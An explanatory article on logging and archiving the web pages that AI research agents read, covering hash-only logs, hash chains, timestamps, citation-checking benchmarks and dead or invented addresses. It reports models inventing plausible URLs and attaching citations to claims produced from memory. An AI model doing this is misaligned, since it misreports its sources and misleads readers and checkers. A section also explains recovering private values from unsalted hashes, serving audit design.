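# Hash-Only Logs and Full Copies of the Web Pages AI Agents Read

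## What an AI agent reads and what can be recorded of it

A web research agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to research a question on the web. The model runs searches, opens some of the results and writes a report that cites sources for its claims, usually by web address. It can read dozens of pages in one run, sometimes hundreds. A reader who doubts a claim can follow its citation, and so can a citation checker, a person or program that tests whether a cited page supports the claim.

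But the address leads to the current version of the page, which may have changed since the agent read it. If the claim is missing, the checker can't tell from the address alone whether the agent misreported the page or somebody edited it afterwards. Whoever runs the agent can guard against this by keeping a record of each page when the agent reads it. The record may be as small as a 32-byte fingerprint or as large as a complete copy, and its contents limit what anyone can later establish about that reading.

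In a hypothetical case, an agent's report cites a city's water page for a lead level of 4 micrograms per litre. Six months later, someone checking the report opens the page and finds 7. The water utility may have published a new measurement, or the page may have shown 7 all along and the agent reported it incorrectly.

### From the server to the model

A web page's content can take up to four forms on its way to the model, so "the page the agent read" is ambiguous, and a checker who mistakes one form for another may draw the wrong conclusion.

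The first form is the raw response, the bytes that the web server sends when the agent's software requests the address. For most pages these are HTML, the markup language of the web, and servers often compress them. Compression alone can make the same content arrive as different bytes. *Digest Fields* (Polli and Pardue, 2024), an internet standard for attaching hashes to web traffic, includes an example in which 19 bytes of data become 39 bytes under gzip and 23 under Brotli, two common compression methods. The receiving software undoes the compression, so a human reader never notices the difference.

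A browser then turns the response into the rendered page. It runs the scripts that came with the HTML, fetches any further data they request and lays out the result. On some sites the raw response contains very little of the page's text. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for the page-reading tool offered with the company's Claude models, states that the tool does not support pages rendered dynamically with JavaScript, the web's scripting language. In an informal test, *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, a long programming tutorial came back as a title, a preview notice and the placeholder of a drop-down menu, without the instructions for any of the programming tools it covered. If the water page loaded its lead figure by script, an agent with such a tool would receive the page without the figure, while a checker with an ordinary browser would see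 it.

Other agents operate a real browser. Many of them give the model an accessibility tree, a structured outline of a page's text and controls like those screen readers use. These agents can also press buttons and fill in forms, so one page can pass through several states during a single visit. *WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for such agents that labels every state an action produces and keeps the earlier states available for reading. An ordinary log of web addresses has no such labels, so an entry for a page with a date menu would not show which date the agent had selected.

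The extracted text comes next. It is what remains after software has removed menus, scripts and advertisements to make the page shorter. Models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token costs money and takes up space in the model's input. *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction* (2025) reports that a page's HTML still runs to about 9,000 tokens after most of the script and style code is removed. Many pages are much longer. In a sample of 14,000 files from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, *Dripper* (2025) finds that 29.3% of pages exceed 32,000 tokens and 21.0% exceed 128,000.

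Some extractors work by fixed rules, such as keeping the parts of a page where text is dense relative to markup. *Dripper* reports that these methods often falter because two pages built on the same template can have very different proportions of text. Other extractors ask a language model to write out the relevant content. This is slow, and the model may add wording the page never had, which is a problem for anyone keeping records. In the index-based method, the model outputs only the positions of the blocks worth keeping, and software reassembles those blocks from the original. The paper's stated motive for this design is speed, but it also helps anyone checking the record, because all the extracted words come from the page.

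Extraction can also drop information that the agent needs. Kim and colleagues describe a question about award winners and their ratings in five football leagues, where the cleaned text of a page still listed "Premier League" but lacked the season results needed to answer the question. They also note that a price means little without the product name and option label, which may be in separate parts of the page. Similarly, extraction could keep the lead level of 4 but drop the heading that identified it as one district's figure, or as last year's. In *Needle in the Web* (2025), a test of how well agents find particular pages, all three open-source agents frequently got empty responses or error messages instead of a page's full contents, even on sites as widely visited as CNN.

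The last form is the delivered text, the part of the extracted text that enters the model's input. It can be much shorter than the extracted text. Anthropic's tool lets the developer set a maximum length and cuts off the rest. Anthropic estimates that a large documentation page of 100 kilobytes comes to about 25,000 tokens, so a limit of 5,000 tokens would deliver only the first fifth. In the informal test of the same tool, a 5,000-token limit ended the text in the middle of a link in the navigation menu, before the tutorial had begun. Glama's *Fetch MCP Server*, which describes a small program that fetches pages for language models, gives a default limit of 5,000 characters, after which the model has to make another request to get the next piece.

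Cutting a page at a fixed length is the crudest method. A newer version of Anthropic's tool lets Claude write code that filters a page before any of it reaches the model's input. One search tool in *Needle in the Web* splits each page into pieces and returns only those that overlap with the search engine's snippet. OpenAI offers developers settings that control how much web text its search tool passes on. Some agents save cleaned pages as files and search them for keywords, so an agent's workspace can contain a complete page even though the model has read only three lines of it.

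Anthropic's tool keeps copies of pages it has fetched and may return one of these, which the documentation says may not be the latest version. OpenAI's tool has a mode that uses only stored results. The live page therefore may not have contained the text at the time the model read it.

An operator can make a record at any of these stages, and each record omits something. The raw response is the best evidence of what the server sent, but it does not show how much of that the model received. Judging the model's conduct requires the delivered text, which omits anything below the point where the tool stopped, such as a correction at the foot of the page.

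### What a hash is

The smallest useful record of a page is a cryptographic hash. A hash function takes data of any length and computes from it a value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, returns 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal digits. In symbols it is a function

H: {0,1}* → {0,1}²⁵⁶

from bit strings of every length to bit strings of length 256. The same input always gives the same value. Since there are far more possible inputs than values, some inputs must share a value, and the security of the function rests on the difficulty of finding them. Nobody should be able to work back from a value to an input that produces it, to find a second input that matches a given one, or to construct any two inputs that collide. Older functions have failed on the last count, and Polli and Pardue's standard rules out two of them, MD5 and SHA-1, wherever someone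 might be trying to cheat.

Suppose the water page contains the line "Lead: 4 micrograms per litre" and an editor changes the 4 to a 7. In the usual character encoding, those digits differ by two bits. The SHA-256 hashes of the old and new lines would differ by about 128 of their 256 bits, as would the hashes of two unrelated books. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether the text changed but not where, so it cannot distinguish an altered lead level from an altered copyright year.

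Because of this sensitivity, the stage at which data is recorded matters. The data in Polli and Pardue's examples is {"hello": "world"} followed by a line break. Its SHA-256 value, in the compact notation they use, begins RK/0qy18. The value for its last nine bytes alone begins jjcgBDWN, and the value for the whole text after Brotli compression begins d435Qo+n. All three are correct hashes of something a server might send for the same address, but an observer could not tell from the values alone that they are related. Spaces also affect the hash, because the standard does not tidy the data before hashing.

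Compressing the content again may not reproduce the hash, because gzip has several compression levels, the label on the response does not normally indicate which one the server used, and different levels can turn the same content into different bytes. Polli and Pardue conclude that a hash of this kind cannot prove the integrity of stored data unless someone has kept the whole content. The same problem arises when software decompresses a response before the application sees it, since the application may be unable to recreate the bytes that were hashed. IETF's *HTTP Unencoded Digest* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, addresses that case with a separate hash of the uncompressed content. The draft has been approved for publication as a proposed standard, according to http.dev's *Unencoded-Digest*.

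A checker who has only the HTML can use a hash of the extracted text only by running the same version of the same extractor with the same settings. The delivered text also depends on length limits and on filtering code that the model may have written for that one occasion. A log entry is hard to use if it doesn't record the stage at which the software computed the hash.

### Four kinds of record

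A hash-only log records the address, the time and a hash for each page the agent read, but none of the page's content. Operators can link the entries in a chain or have an outside party timestamp them, which makes later tampering easier to detect.

A full capture is a copy of the whole page as the agent's software received or displayed it, stored in one of several archive formats. A selective capture keeps only some passages, usually those the agent cited.

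A deduplicated archive stores identical content once and points to it from every record that refers to it. If an agent reads an unchanged page thirty times, the archive holds thirty small entries and one copy of the page.

Some operators already have part of such a record. Anthropic's fetch tool returns the address, the retrieved text and the time of retrieval. If the developer turns on citations, Claude's answer also includes each cited passage and its position in the document. These responses are enough to preserve the cited passages if the developer saves them instead of discarding them after each run.

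### What a citation checker asks

A checker with a claim, a citation and perhaps a record has five questions to work through:

1. Did the agent fetch this address?
2. Is the page the same now as it was then?
3. Was the cited passage on the page then?
4. Does the passage support the claim?
5. If it does not, did the agent err or did the page change?

It is not always obvious whether an agent has read a page, since it may have seen only a line about it in a list of search results. OpenAI's search tool reports separate actions for running a search, opening a page and searching within a page. It can also return the complete list of addresses consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. When Anthropic's fetch tool cannot load a page, the response still carries the code that normally signals success and contains the error inside it, so a log that recorded only the code would count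 the failure as a reading.

If the answer to the second question is yes, the checker can easily answer the third by looking for the passage on the live page. Otherwise, the checker needs some of the old content, either from the operator's own record or from someone else's archive. Checkers today often have neither and must rely on the live page.

The fourth question is about meaning. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long web research tasks, scores both correctness (whether the answer meets the requirements of the task) and attribution (whether the cited sources back each statement in the answer). An agent could give the city's true lead level but cite a page that never mentions lead, or it could accurately copy a wrong figure from the page it cites. The benchmark's automated judge uses a screenshot of the cited page as part of its evidence. The screenshot captures the page at the rendered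 stage, so it may include a figure or heading that extraction removed before the model read anything. Many of the benchmark's tasks also have answers that change over time, such as the contents of a shop's catalogue, so a citation can stop matching its page even though the agent did its work properly.

For the water page, the fifth question is which number the page showed on the day the agent read it. If it showed 4, the page has since changed and the agent reported it accurately. If it showed 7 and no 4 appeared anywhere, the agent made an error. A harder case is a page that showed both, say 4 as the average and 7 as the highest reading, but lost the labels in extraction. The report would then be misleading even though the model repeated what it received. To find out which component failed, the developer who has to fix it would need both the delivered text and the page.

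## Checking citations when no record was kept

If the operator kept no record, a checker can only load the cited address again and compare the claim with whatever comes back. Researchers who measure citation accuracy usually work this way, because they have the agent's finished report but little or no record of the run. A stored record is worth keeping only if it lets a checker establish more than they could by reloading the page.

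### How an automated checker reads a cited page

One such procedure is FACT, short for Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, introduced it to score the reports that research agents wrote for 100 tasks, and *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) still uses it. It has four steps:

1. A language model goes through the report and pulls out each factual statement together with the address cited for it.
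2. The model looks for statements that give the same fact under the same address and keeps only one of them.
3. Software retrieves the text of each cited page through Jina Reader, a service that turns web pages into text.
4. The model compares the statement with that text and returns one of two verdicts, "support" or "not support".

A report's accuracy is the number of supported pairs divided by the number of distinct pairs, or zero if the report cites nothing. An agent's citation accuracy is its average report accuracy over all tasks. A second score counts the supported pairs per report. In the spring of 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Research averaged 111 supported pairs with 81% accuracy, OpenAI's Deep Research averaged 41 with 78%, and Perplexity's averaged 31 with 90%.

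For the city's water page, the pair would be the statement that the lead level is 4 micrograms per litre and the page's address. If a checker loads the page six months later and the level listed is 7, it returns "not support". That result is correct for the page it loaded, but the score counts it as the agent's failure even if the page changed after the agent read it.

The published procedure gives no rule for pages that will not load, so whoever implements it has to choose one. Suppose a report has 100 pairs: 72 are supported, 18 are not, and 10 point to pages that fail to load. Counting those 10 as "not support" gives an accuracy of 72%, while leaving them out gives 80%. This difference is larger than the gap between Google's and OpenAI's agents. An implementer may even count failed pages as "not support" by accident, if the retrieval service returns an error message as ordinary text and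 the model then finds no support for the claim in it.

The model's verdicts seem fairly reliable when it has the right text. Du and colleagues compared them with human judgments on 100 pairs, and the model matched 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. *Mind2Web 2* reports a more detailed check of its own judge, in which a person repeated 720 small judgments. Only seven of the judge's verdicts were wrong, and in four of those the relevant text was in a collapsed section of the page that automated retrieval had missed. Retrieval therefore caused more errors than reading did, although the benchmark's designers had tried to avoid tasks with such pages.

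Some checkers test whether a statement is true instead of whether the cited page supports it. The checker in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) looks for outside evidence and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown, so a statement can pass even if the cited page never contained it. The "unknown" label is an advantage over FACT because it separates missing evidence from evidence against the statement.

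### Dead pages and invented addresses

An address can fail because somebody removed the page or because the page never existed. Language models sometimes invent plausible addresses, just as they invent references to papers. The agent is at fault if it invented the address, but not if somebody removed the page, which is common on the web.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to distinguish invented addresses from those of pages that had gone offline. They requested every address in the reports that ten systems had written for Du and colleagues' benchmark, which they call DRBench. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not resolve, meaning that the server returned an error or the connection failed. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses did not resolve and also had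 no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of past versions of web pages. The paper gives the dataset's size as 53,090 addresses, but its figures for the ten systems add up to only 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems whose reports were available.

The results for five of the ten systems show how much the mix of failures varies:

| System | Addresses | Did not resolve | No archived copy | Archived copy exists |
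|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

A second dataset contains 168,021 addresses that three models with web search gathered for ExpertQA, a collection of questions from experts in 32 fields. About 8% of the addresses did not resolve, with rates from 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate also varied by field, and for Claude it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. The researchers took these addresses from the sources that the models' search tools returned, not from the text of the answers, so a failure is more likely to reflect an outdated search index than an address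 the model made up.

The researchers classify a failed address as stale if the Wayback Machine has a copy from any date, because the page once existed, and as hallucinated if it has none. They leave out addresses whose server answered with code 403, which means that it refused access, because such pages usually exist.

This rule's accuracy depends on the archive's coverage. Suppose the city published its lead report as a separate page, the agent read it there, and the city deleted it during a redesign before the archive had copied it. The rule would classify a real page as an invention. It can also count an invented address as real, since some sites return a normal-looking page for any address, even one that never existed. Such an address would count as working while the site still responds, and as stale once the site stops responding if the archive had copied the page.

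Rao and colleagues call their rate of invented addresses a lower bound, which seems too strong. They acknowledge that real pages missing from the archive inflate the count, but argue that other choices, such as leaving out the 403 responses, lower the estimate by more. Nobody has measured how many of the dead addresses belonged to real pages that the archive missed, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the published one.

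The zero in the table's last row is also hard to interpret. Four OpenAI models with search had about 110 failed addresses between them, and the archive had no copy of any of them. The researchers conclude that the models invented every one. That may be right, but a tracking code at the end of each address could also have kept the archive from matching it to existing copies.

Even if a cited address never existed, the agent may have read the page it meant to cite. The error analysis in *Mind2Web 2* includes two cases that the rule would treat alike. In one, an open-source agent made up an Amazon purchase link without visiting Amazon. In the other, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a browser, found the correct page about a fellowship but reported an address that differed from the real one by a few words. Someone with the list of pages Operator had opened could have quickly corrected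 the link.

Rao and colleagues read the stale addresses as a sign that an agent really searched the web but used an index containing some dead pages. However, Du and colleagues date their reports to April and May 2025, and the test of the addresses appeared a year later. Some pages may have been live when the agent cited them, and a single later test can't show when they went offline.

### What urlhealth can repair

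The same researchers released urlhealth, an 83-line program that an agent can call to test its citations before it finishes an answer. The program labels an address "live" if the server returns the normal success code. If the server returns 404 ("not found"), the program labels the address "dead" if the Wayback Machine has a copy and "likely hallucinated" if it has none. It labels every other outcome, such as a refusal or a failed connection, "unknown".

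In a trial on 435 ExpertQA questions, three models used the tool to check and replace their own citations. The share of addresses that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool helps only if the model acts on its results. In an earlier trial, the much smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool repeatedly but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged.

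Between 10% and 20% of the addresses that the three models proposed remained unknown. The researchers used an automated browser to open 600 unknown addresses from a run without correction. Of these, 11% were dead, 32% displayed normally and 57% belonged to working sites that blocked access with a paywall, a bot test or a similar barrier. The paper therefore counts 89% as "live or blocked". That is reasonable for checking whether a page exists, but a citation checker needs to read the page, and a blocked page is little more use than a missing one. Unknown addresses made up about a fifth of that run, so if the sample is representative, roughly one cited page in nine exists but is closed to an automated checker.

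A study's results can depend heavily on how it counts sites that limit automated requests, such as Reddit. GPT-5.1 returned over 15,000 Reddit addresses. The researchers opened some by hand and then counted them all as live, which gave the model a failure rate of 8.5%. Counting them all as failures would have raised the rate to 26.7%.

The "live" label also doesn't show whether the page supports the claim. Where possible, urlhealth requests the server's response code without downloading the page. The water page would pass this test whether it gave the lead figure as 4, gave it as 7, or left it out. When an agent replaces a dead address with a working one, the answer's history can also become harder to trace, because the new page may support the claim without being its original source.

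### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all the systems in these measurements. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the companies have since released successors to these as well. Its checker splits each report into sentences and matches them to citations. It then loads the cited pages and checks whether each link works, whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supports the facts in the sentence.

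For the eleven OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, between 94% and 100% of links worked, even with refusals and timeouts counted as failures. At least 80% of the citations led to a page on the right topic. But the share of citations where the page supported the stated facts ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. As the researchers raised the limit on an agent's tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked, so checking links alone would have missed this decline.

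The better link rates may reflect how this checker worked rather than newer models inventing fewer addresses. The checker could run a page's scripts, and it loaded the cited pages as the next step after the agent wrote its report, so they probably had little time to disappear. For the same reason, changes to the pages can explain only a small part of the unsupported claims. The rest must come from the agents or the checker itself.

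The checker itself may cause a sizable share of the errors. The software applies a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in it that has no citation of its own, so an agent that meant to cite only the last sentence would lose points for the others. The model judges the topic from only the first 5,000 characters of the page, and the paper doesn't specify whether the fact check has the same limit. If it does, a lead level in a table near the bottom of the water page would count as unsupported. The fact check also gives a zero to claims that the page contradicts, claims that it doesn't mention and claims that the model is uncertain about.

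These rules make it risky to compare the results with the 78% to 90% that Du and colleagues found for three older agents. Besides the models, the software's method of pairing sentences with sources and the time between writing and checking also differ.

### Saving the cited pages before judging them

A checker can reduce the effect of later changes to the cited pages by saving them soon after the agent finishes. In *Mind2Web 2*, the evaluators cache web pages before they judge the answers. They can then rerun a judgment or settle a dispute using the same text, even if the live page has changed.

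The copies in such a cache must come from a separate visit made after the agent wrote its answer, so they may differ from the pages the agent read. The evaluators can't know which pages an answer will cite until they have the answer. Their judge also receives only the answer and its citations, and most of the systems tested are closed commercial products.

How much this matters depends on the page. A city that publishes its lead levels once a year will rarely change the figure between an agent's morning visit and an evaluator's visit that afternoon. Hotel availability, one of the benchmark's examples, can change within minutes. The researchers identify 57 of their tasks as explicitly time-dependent and exclude tasks whose answers change almost constantly, such as exchange rates. A cache made on a later visit is therefore more dependable for this benchmark than it would be for research on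 arbitrary topics.

The agent and the evaluator may also see different content when the page has not changed. The server may send them different versions, or the agent may have chosen a date from a menu that the evaluator's software did not change. If the software can't get past a barrier, a person can open the page by hand and save it. That copy helps a judge decide whether the page supports the claim, but it is not evidence that the agent got past the same barrier.

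### What the live page leaves open

Re-fetching a cited page answers only one of the checker's five questions, whether the passage supports the claim, and only for the current version of the page. It can't show whether the agent fetched the address. The model may have produced the claim from memory and then attached a convenient source that supports it. Rao and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Wallat and colleagues, according to which up to 57% of citations in systems that retrieve documents before answering may have been added this way.

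The cited pages are also a poor guide to what an agent read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* analyses about 14,000 logged conversations between users and models with web search. Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. Google's Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers and produced 34% of its responses without explicitly fetching online content. If an agent took the lead level of 4 from a page it didn't cite, a checker who opened only the water page could not discover this.

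Without an earlier copy, the checker also can't tell whether the page has changed or whether it contained the cited passage when the agent visited. A last-revised date on the page may help if the site keeps it accurate, and so may a public archive. If the Wayback Machine has copies from the week before and the week after the agent's visit, and both show a 4, the page almost certainly showed a 4 during the visit. But many pages won't have copies that close together, and urlhealth checks only whether a copy exists.

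Without a record, a checker often cannot tell whether the agent misquoted the page or the page changed. Suppose an agent misreports 100 out of 1,000 citations, and the relevant passage later changes on 5% of the pages. Of the 900 accurate citations, 45 will also fail the check. The checker will find about 145 failures, and nearly a third of them will not be the agent's fault. Someone who knew how often such passages change could correct the agent's overall score, but could not identify the 45 accurate citations that failed.

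## What a hash-only log proves

A log with a hash of every page the agent read can settle some of these cases. If someone disputes the figure for lead on the city's water page, a checker can load the page again, hash it in the same way and compare the result with the log. The meaning of a match or mismatch depends on which form of the page the software hashed, and on how far the checker can trust whoever kept the log.

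### How the entries form a chain

On its own, an entry in such a log is easy to alter. An operator whose agent misread the water page could later replace the logged hash with a more convenient one. A chained log makes this harder by including in each entry a hash of the entry before it. If eᵢ is entry number i and cᵢ is its hash, then

eᵢ = (i, addressᵢ, timeᵢ, page hashᵢ, cᵢ₋₁) and cᵢ = H(eᵢ).

Suppose the log has 200 entries and the water page is entry 50. Changing the page hash in that entry also changes c₅₀, which no longer matches the value stored in entry 51. Correcting entry 51 changes c₅₁, and so on to the end of the log. A program verifies the chain by recomputing every hash from the first entry and reporting the first mismatch. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do. The system uses this kind of chain, and its verifier can distinguish a gap in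 the numbering from an altered entry.

But calculating the hashes requires no secret, so someone with full access to the log can alter entry 50, recompute the 150 entries after it almost instantly, and produce a chain that passes every test. They can also delete the last ten entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. According to *aiAuthZ*, a complete rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with a hash stored outside the system.

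### What an outside timestamp adds

One way to stop the operator from changing the latest hash is to send it to a time-stamping authority, a service that signs hashes together with the current time. *RFC 3161* (Adams, 2001) sets out the usual protocol. The operator sends c₂₀₀, and the authority returns a signed token without seeing the log. The token is evidence that the hash "existed before a particular time". Since c₂₀₀ depends on every earlier entry, one token covers all 200. If the token dates from midnight on 3 March and the operator changes any of those entries afterwards, the log will no longer match the token.

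The token proves only that the log existed by a certain time. An operator could write an entry at 11 p.m., give it a time of 9 a.m. and still get a valid token at midnight. More frequent timestamps limit how far an entry can be backdated. A token also can't show that a reading was recent. Including something nobody could have known earlier, such as that day's closing share prices, would show that the entry was recent, but the page might still have come from a stored copy.

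Public ledgers can take the place of an authority. *Difficulties of Timestamping Archived Web Pages* (Aturban, Nelson and Weigle, 2017) describes OriginStamp, a service that combines all the hashes it receives in a day into a single hash and records it in a Bitcoin transaction, whose time anyone can look up. Other services combine hashes in a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value remains. Such a service can prove that a particular hash was among a million by supplying only 20 other hashes, one for each level of the tree.

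### Two proposed formats

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) and *AIVS*, short for Agentic Integrity Verification Standard (Stone, 2026), are recent drafts that apply these methods to AI agents. Neither is a standard, though both have the word in their full titles. They are on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as individual submissions, which the IETF has not endorsed. Sharif hopes the *Agent Audit Trail* format will become a standard, but the IETF's status page for the March version shows no sign that any IETF group has taken it up. Both drafts will expire in early 2027 unless their authors renew them.

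In the Agent Audit Trail, reading a page produces two records. One contains a hash of the parameters the agent sent to its page-reading tool, and the other contains a hash of the tool's response. Each record also contains the hash of the previous record, and an operator can attach a token from a time-stamping authority. Sharif estimates that requesting a token takes 50 to 200 milliseconds and recommends requesting tokens in batches.

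The format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log to keep personal data out. The page's address is one of the parameters, so it appears only as part of a hash. To find the entry for the water page, a citation checker would have to reproduce the parameters exactly as the agent's software wrote them, including any length limit. The response hash covers whatever the tool returned, which may be extracted text instead of the raw page.

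An AIVS log can contain an action's inputs and outputs in readable form, but its hash chain covers only seven fields: the entry's number, session, action type, tool, cost, time and previous hash. Stone leaves out the inputs and outputs so that operators can shorten or redact them without breaking the chain. Someone could therefore change the lead level in a stored output from 7 to 4, and the verification program in the bundle would still report that the session was "intact and unmodified". The draft's claim that its chain exposes a change to any field is true only of those seven.

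The draft also defines a smaller record, AIVS-Micro, which is much closer to the hash-only log that a citation checker needs. It contains the page's address, the time, a hash of the page as the browser built it, a hash of the scanning program and a label for where the scan took place. A digital signature covers all of these. Stone puts the size at about 200 bytes, although the fields written out in full come to nearly 400. The records do not form a chain, so if an operator discarded some, nobody could tell from the rest.

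### When the hashes match

When the hashes match, the checker can treat the live page as the page the agent received, because two different pages will practically never have the same SHA-256 hash. If the cited passage is on the page now, it was also there when the agent received it. If the page gives a lead level of 7 and no 4 appears anywhere, the agent or its software made the error. This check requires storing only the 32-byte hash and a few details, not a copy of the page.

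However, a match covers only the data that the software hashed. Aturban and colleagues demonstrated this by building a web archive and tampering with a NASA page about carbon dioxide that they had stored in it. They changed the latest measurement in the text from 406.31 to 270.31 parts per million, and the hash of the HTML changed. They then altered an image of a graph showing past levels, but the hash stayed the same because the HTML contains only the image's address. The hash did change when they included the embedded files.

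The water page could mislead a checker in the same way if a script loaded its lead figure. The utility might change the 4 to a 7 in a separate data file and leave the HTML untouched. The hashes would match, but the checker would see a 7 in the browser and blame the agent for an error it had not made. For such pages, the software should hash the rendered text or every file that contributes to it.

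### When the hashes differ

A mismatch shows that something differs, but not what changed, where, or by how much. The utility may have corrected the lead level or replaced a holiday notice, or the checker may have hashed a slightly different form of the page. Many sites make trivial changes so often that mismatches are routine. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence that the cited passage changed, and no evidence that the agent misreported it.

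The checker still has the live page, and can combine what it shows with the result of the comparison:

| Live page | Hashes match | Hashes differ |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | The page supported the claim when the agent read it | The page supports the claim now, but may not have done so then |
| Does not support the claim | The agent or its software made an error | The agent made an error, the page changed, or both |

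In the earlier example, the agent misreports 100 of 1,000 citations, and another 45 fail because the relevant passage later changed. If 40% of all the pages have changed in some way, usually trivially, about 60 of the 100 misreported pages will still match their logged hashes, and the checker can attribute those errors to the agent. The checker can't distinguish the other 40 from the 45 accurate citations that failed. With the log, the checker could therefore explain about 60 of the 145 failures, compared with none if the operator had kept no record. If 90% of the pages had changed, the checker could explain only about 10.

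### When the page is gone

If the city has deleted the water page, the checker has nothing to compare and can't recover the text from the hash. But the hash can authenticate a copy that someone else kept, such as a page saved by a resident or an old backup at the utility. If the copy's hash matches the one in the log, the copy is what the agent's software hashed. The checker doesn't have to trust the resident, because anyone who altered the figure would need to find a second page with the same hash.

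This works best when different people keep the copy and the hash. In *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework*, Aturban, Alam and colleagues (2019) point out that someone who breaks into an archive can probably change its stored hashes along with its pages. They cite the case of Joy-Ann Reid, an American television host who in 2018 disputed old posts from her blog, claiming that someone had tampered with the blog or its archived copies. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies. An independent record of the hashes could have strengthened its case by showing whether the copies had changed since the record began.

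The researchers propose making such records routinely. Their software hashes an archived page, publishes the hash in a file about 2% of the size of the page's content, and sends that file to several other archives. An agent's log could serve the same purpose for the pages it covers, although the operator probably would not have intended this.

The copy has to be in the form the software originally hashed. A screenshot or a printed page will never match a hash of HTML, however accurate it is, and many archives alter pages when displaying them. A copy that doesn't match the hash may therefore still show the right lead level.

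### Recovering a missing number

A checker can sometimes recover lost content from a hash by guessing what changed. Suppose the live water page shows a lead level of 7, its hash differs from the logged one, and the checker suspects that only the lead level changed. They can replace the 7 in the current HTML with the 4 that the agent reported and hash the result. If it equals the logged hash, the page showed a 4 when the agent read it, and the checker has cleared the agent in one attempt without an old copy of the page.

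If 4 doesn't produce a match, the checker can try every whole number from 0 to 999. Sharif reports that hashing a typical log record takes about 0.01 milliseconds, so 1,000 attempts would take about a hundredth of a second. Web pages are usually longer, but an ordinary computer would still finish within a few seconds. A candidate that matches is almost certainly the original, because the chance that any wrong candidate would match is below 1,000 in 2²⁵⁶. If the matching number were 5, the checker would know that the utility had changed the page and that the agent had misreported it.

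The search grows quickly with the number of unknown details, because the possibilities multiply:

- One number from 0 to 999 and a revision date within the past year give 365,000 candidates, or about four seconds at Sharif's speed.
- Three such numbers give a billion candidates, or almost three hours.
- Six give 10¹⁸ candidates, which would take a single processor more than 300,000 years.

The method cannot feasibly recover a rewritten paragraph or the long random codes that many sites insert into their HTML at each visit. It requires a nearly complete copy of the old page and a good idea of what changed. If no candidate matches, the checker learns only that another part of the page also differs or that the missing value was outside the range they tried.

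### Hashes used for secrecy

People who have no right to see the data can run the same search. The Agent Audit Trail relies on hashes to keep personal data out of its records, and Sharif writes that one of these hashes "cannot be reversed to recover the original data". Nobody can run SHA-256 backwards, but if the data is predictable, someone can recover it by hashing likely values until one matches.

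If an agent opens a page on a clinic's website whose text is the same for every patient except for the word "positive" or "negative", anyone with the log and a sample page can find out the result by computing two hashes. If the agent sent a tool only a patient's date of birth, an outsider could try all 36,500 or so dates in the past century in under half a second.

The draft's example log shows how recognisable such values are. A hash of an agent's reasoning begins 6b86b273ff34fce1, as does the SHA-256 hash of the single character "1". A hash of an agent's input begins like that of the word "test". These are obviously placeholders, but the hashes of other short, common inputs would be just as easy to recognise.

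The usual defence is a salt, a random value that the software adds to the data before hashing it. The log then contains H(salt ‖ page) instead of H(page), where ‖ means that one follows the other. If the salt is secret and has 128 random bits, an outsider would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts for each candidate page. A salt that the attacker can read, like those that websites usually store beside hashed passwords, prevents the attacker from looking up the hash in a table prepared beforehand but not from guessing one password at a time. The Agent Audit Trail has an optional random value in each record for detecting repeated records, but this value is readable in the log and is not used to hash the content.

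A secret salt also makes the log harder to use. A checker can't compare anything with the entry until the operator hands over the salt, and if the operator loses it, the hash becomes useless. An operator could also pretend to have lost the salt for an embarrassing entry. Every entry needs its own salt, because revealing a shared one to settle a dispute would let people test guesses about the content behind all the other entries. With separate salts, two readings of an unchanged page would produce different hashes, so nobody could tell from the log alone that the page had stayed the same.

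A salt does not let the operator substitute a different page later, because finding another salt and page that give the same hash is as hard as finding any other collision. For a public page such as the city's, the only secret is that the agent read it, so most operators would probably do better without a salt. Whether the hash of a private page still counts as personal data is a legal question.

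### What the log-keeper could fake

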